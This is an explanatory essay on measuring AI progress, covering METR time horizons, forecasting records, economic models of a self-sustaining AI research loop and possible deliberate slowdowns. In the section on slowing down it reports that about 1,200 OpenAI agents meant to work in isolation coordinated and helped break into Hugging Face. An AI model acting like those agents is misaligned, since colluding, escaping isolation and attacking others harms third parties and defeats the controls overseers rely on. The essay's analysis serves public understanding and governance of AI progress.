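### Half the time, or four times in five

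Few people would hand over a job to a system that fails half the time. METR therefore also gives an 80% time horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
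| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, which would be a large increase within a few months. Over longer periods, METR finds the two horizons growing at similar rates.

The two numbers aren't independent, because METR fits only *h* and β. Getting better at very long tasks can therefore flatten a model's fitted curve and lower its 80% horizon. Horizons at higher success rates can't be measured reliably. The formula would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

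The Bayesian post claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they apply to tasks of average difficulty for their length, while users face tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose that half of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty and a model solves 80% of them, a quarter are much harder and it solves 10%, and a quarter are much easier and it solves 99%. The model then solves only 67% of one-hour tasks overall, so its 80% horizon must be shorter than an hour. By this reasoning, the best models' 80% horizon was about 6 minutes in early 2026.

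METR staff answered that their curve already includes the hard tasks, because they fit it to every attempt at every task of a given length. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the post's method gives 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. METR's value at the time was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post's method counts errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. The post's author agreed that METR doesn't measure average tasks, but did not agree that it measures random ones. METR's reply seems sound on the main point, and a tenfold error looks unlikely.

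### From METR's tasks to real work

One of the main researchers behind the original paper has listed ways people overread its results. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. The horizon also applies mainly to software and research tasks, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a company can automate, partly because failures on longer tasks take people more time to fix.

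The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that software can score. METR times people who are new to the project, so they take longer than an employee would. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

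Developers can also train models on tasks similar to the test tasks, since any task that software can grade is suitable for reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time. Many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies openly target. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

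METR's list still endorses the long-run rate of growth. Because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even large errors in the times recorded for humans have little effect on that rate.

AI companies' internal records can be used to check these measurements against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

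| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam uses such data to argue that real capability is far lower than METR's chart suggests and grows much more slowly. He estimates that the length of tasks completed with 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

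He seems right about the level, but how fast the horizon has grown depends on the success rate used. Applying METR's formula to the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two ranges, and researchers may have given their agents harder work over time. It suggests that models are quickly becoming able to do longer research tasks some of the time, while the length of the tasks they can do reliably has grown little.

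### How the forecasts fared

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts were much too conservative. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours estimates, in a figure reproduced by Naam, that the best models are at 30 to 40 hours. If he is right, her median was too low, but the models are still within her 20th-to-80th percentile range.

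Forecasting panels have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, and its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

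Forecasts of real work, by contrast, have been too high. In its fast scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* expected models to complete months-long software tasks by late 2026. Naam estimates that such tasks are more than 100 times longer than those models can manage reliably inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project had warned that tasks in real jobs might be much harder than benchmark tasks of the same length.

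## Whether AI research can keep its own growth going

So far, people have done most of the research that makes AI systems better. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement would also produce better researchers, and growth might sustain itself or even speed up. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

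The word "unquestionably" goes too far. A better machine also faces a harder task, because its predecessors have already made the easiest improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe the growth of a technology with the equation

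growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is software quality, for example how much a model can do with a given amount of computing.
- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
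- *c* is a constant.

When people do the research, *A* rises and *A*^(−β) falls, so growth stays exponential only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The chip industry had to increase its research staff in this way. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

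As *A* rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called *r*, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The first doubling of *A* takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two invented ones that start at the same speed.

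| Increase in *A* | Months if λ − β = 0.39 | Months if λ − β = 0 | Months if λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8-fold | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 32-fold | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| 512-fold | 17 | 41 | 107 |

In the accelerating case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as it is today. Two months later the equation gives an infinite *A*, so it must stop being accurate before then. In the slowing case *A* still rises 512-fold, but this takes nine years.

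### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate *r* from past growth. If *A* grows at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which gives

*r* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *R*

Chip density doubled every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so *r* was about 5. This did not lead to explosive growth because people did the research, and denser chips did not increase the number of researchers.

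For AI, Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in each of three subfields, and progress by the fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a slowdown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. It drew heavily on earlier estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

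The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although economists normally expect extra researchers to get in one another's way. A likely reason is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, and gains from that growth were attributed to researchers. Some methods also work much better at large scale. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that pre-training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

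Other errors make AI research look less able to keep its own growth going. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

The 17-month figure also depends on the starting speed. If software efficiency only triples each year, which is another common estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold acceleration takes about two and a half years.

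### Experiments need chips

Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people and λ really were 1.40, progress would become 400,000 times faster.

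Such a result is a warning that the model leaves out something important. Researchers can't tell whether most new training methods work without trying them, and trials use chips. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A simple way to include this is

*R* = labour^*s* × computing^(1 − *s*)

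where *s* is the weight of labour in research effort. If AI labour grows in proportion to *A* but computing for experiments stays fixed, growth accelerates only if *s*λ exceeds β. With the values above, *s* has to be larger than 0.72. In a company that spends its research budget efficiently, *s* equals labour's share of the budget. Salaries have made up only about a third of the cost of developing large models, by one estimate. With *s* at one-third, *s*λ is 0.47 and growth slows down.

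That calculation assumes that labour can partly replace computing. Extra labour would help more than the calculation implies if better researchers could learn more from small experiments, and less if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models. In the second case, the limited data suggest that no software explosion would be possible. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Developers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, but researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

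The same disagreement appears in estimates of how much AI assistance has sped up research. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company nevertheless estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' productivity, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.3-fold on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8-fold on Redwood's.

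AI could also help supply more computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. Those loops take much longer because they require building factories.

Steps that AI can't do would also limit how much it speeds up research. If a tenth of the work still takes people as long as before and AI does the rest instantly, research gets only ten times faster, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

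### The time each generation takes

The equation treats growth as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped with the next. In practice an AI system has to find improvements, developers have to build them into a successor, and the successor has to start work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that whether growth can head towards infinity depends on it. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so *A* stays finite.

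He illustrates the opposite case with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. Growth has become exponential again, with a doubling time of three months instead of two years.

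Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it, generations get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off, as on a logistic curve.

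This sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by the same factor. Smaller and smaller gains would end the third phase sooner.

Training runs can now take three months or more, which probably sets a minimum time between model generations. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling takes 16 days. To keep up that pace with three-month runs, each new model would have to be more than 50 times better than the last. Developers can improve an existing model more quickly through post-training, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible without a new training run.

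Even with a minimum generation time, growth could be too fast to be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show where growth is heading. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but a quantity that kept growing this way would not reach infinity in a finite time.

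### How far software could improve

Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, but gives no numbers for them. One estimate is that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Nobody has a similar estimate for software, because nobody knows what the best possible learning method looks like.

The human brain gives a rough idea of how efficient AI software could become. Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person learns everything they know by age 30 with about 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as many. Software as efficient as the brain would therefore be about nine doublings away, or a little over three years at one doubling every 4.5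 months. Davidson and Houlden also use human learning to estimate how far software is from its limits, in a Forethought paper on the size of a software explosion.

The comparison is very uncertain. If Carlsmith's figure is off by a factor of 100 either way, the room for improvement ranges from 5-fold to 50,000-fold. The comparison also ignores what evolution contributed to the brain before birth. On the other hand, nothing suggests the brain is the best learner physics allows. Improvements of this size have happened before. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

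### How much research AI does already

AI systems do a large and growing share of the work inside AI companies, but most of the evidence comes from the companies and their staff.

| Measure | Change | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
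| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4-fold | Anthropic's staff |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | workers surveyed by METR |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by its coding agents | 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

In the second row, "led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI has also published a chart that, according to the programmer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

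These figures show how much companies use AI, but not how much faster their models improve. Higher spending and more lines of code do not necessarily mean better research. The survey answers are probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

Public tests show rapid gains in some research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of scientific papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of that test fifteen months later. Original improvements are harder. In one public contest, volunteers had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000 to improve it further. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

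Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot that quickly gathers the low-hanging fruit but leaves the rest to people. Early gains from a new AI system can therefore be large but short-lived. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees.

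### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is now. They ask whether progress would accelerate without any more people or chips, and multiply three quantities:

- Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.
- Each 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI.
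- Each extra ECI point raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.

For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in a model's score has to raise engineers' productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If the staff's fourfold gain is real, each of those points raised productivity by about 9%, well below the required 15%.

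Different assumptions can reverse this result. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%. Another estimate puts software efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the top of METR's survey range, each point added about 4%, below either threshold. Labour is also only part of research effort, so these percentages overstate the effect. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but two of the researchers behind the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and can't rule out a rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations do not measure how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

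Across the industry, the ECI has risen at a steady pace since late 2024. If automation were already greatly speeding up progress, measured capability should be rising faster. Naam also argues that useful capability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

Anthropic's own models improved faster in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the company's estimates of the trend up to Mythos Preview. If the change began with Opus 4.5, the growth rate rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Opus 4.6, the rate rose 4.28-fold. The second figure depends on a jump over just two months, and Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model. Faster growth can also have causes other than automated research. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

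Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that under some tentative extrapolations, AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they consider full automation within a few years a serious possibility. They rely partly on Cunningham and colleagues for the claim about the threshold, and Whitfill worked on both that calculation and the estimates of *r*, so their agreement does not independently confirm the earlier result.

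Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also questions whether automated AI research would soon lead to superhuman ability in every field.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also deliberately slow this growth. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, and many of them helped break into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

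A pause that short loses about a tenth of a doubling if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Growth then resumes at its old rate, or faster if the company has used the time to buy chips and develop methods. A lasting limit on the speed of progress has a much larger effect. In the accelerating case in the table, software improves 512-fold in 17 months, but this would take 41 months if growth were held to its starting rate.

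If only one company slows down, its competitors can overtake it and the best available model improves almost as quickly as before. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to verify agreements between companies or countries, pause particular research workloads in data centres and limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except one it favours. Public opposition can also slow growth. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

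To enforce a speed limit, regulators would need to know how fast AI is improving inside the companies before they release the models. Regulators now depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter.
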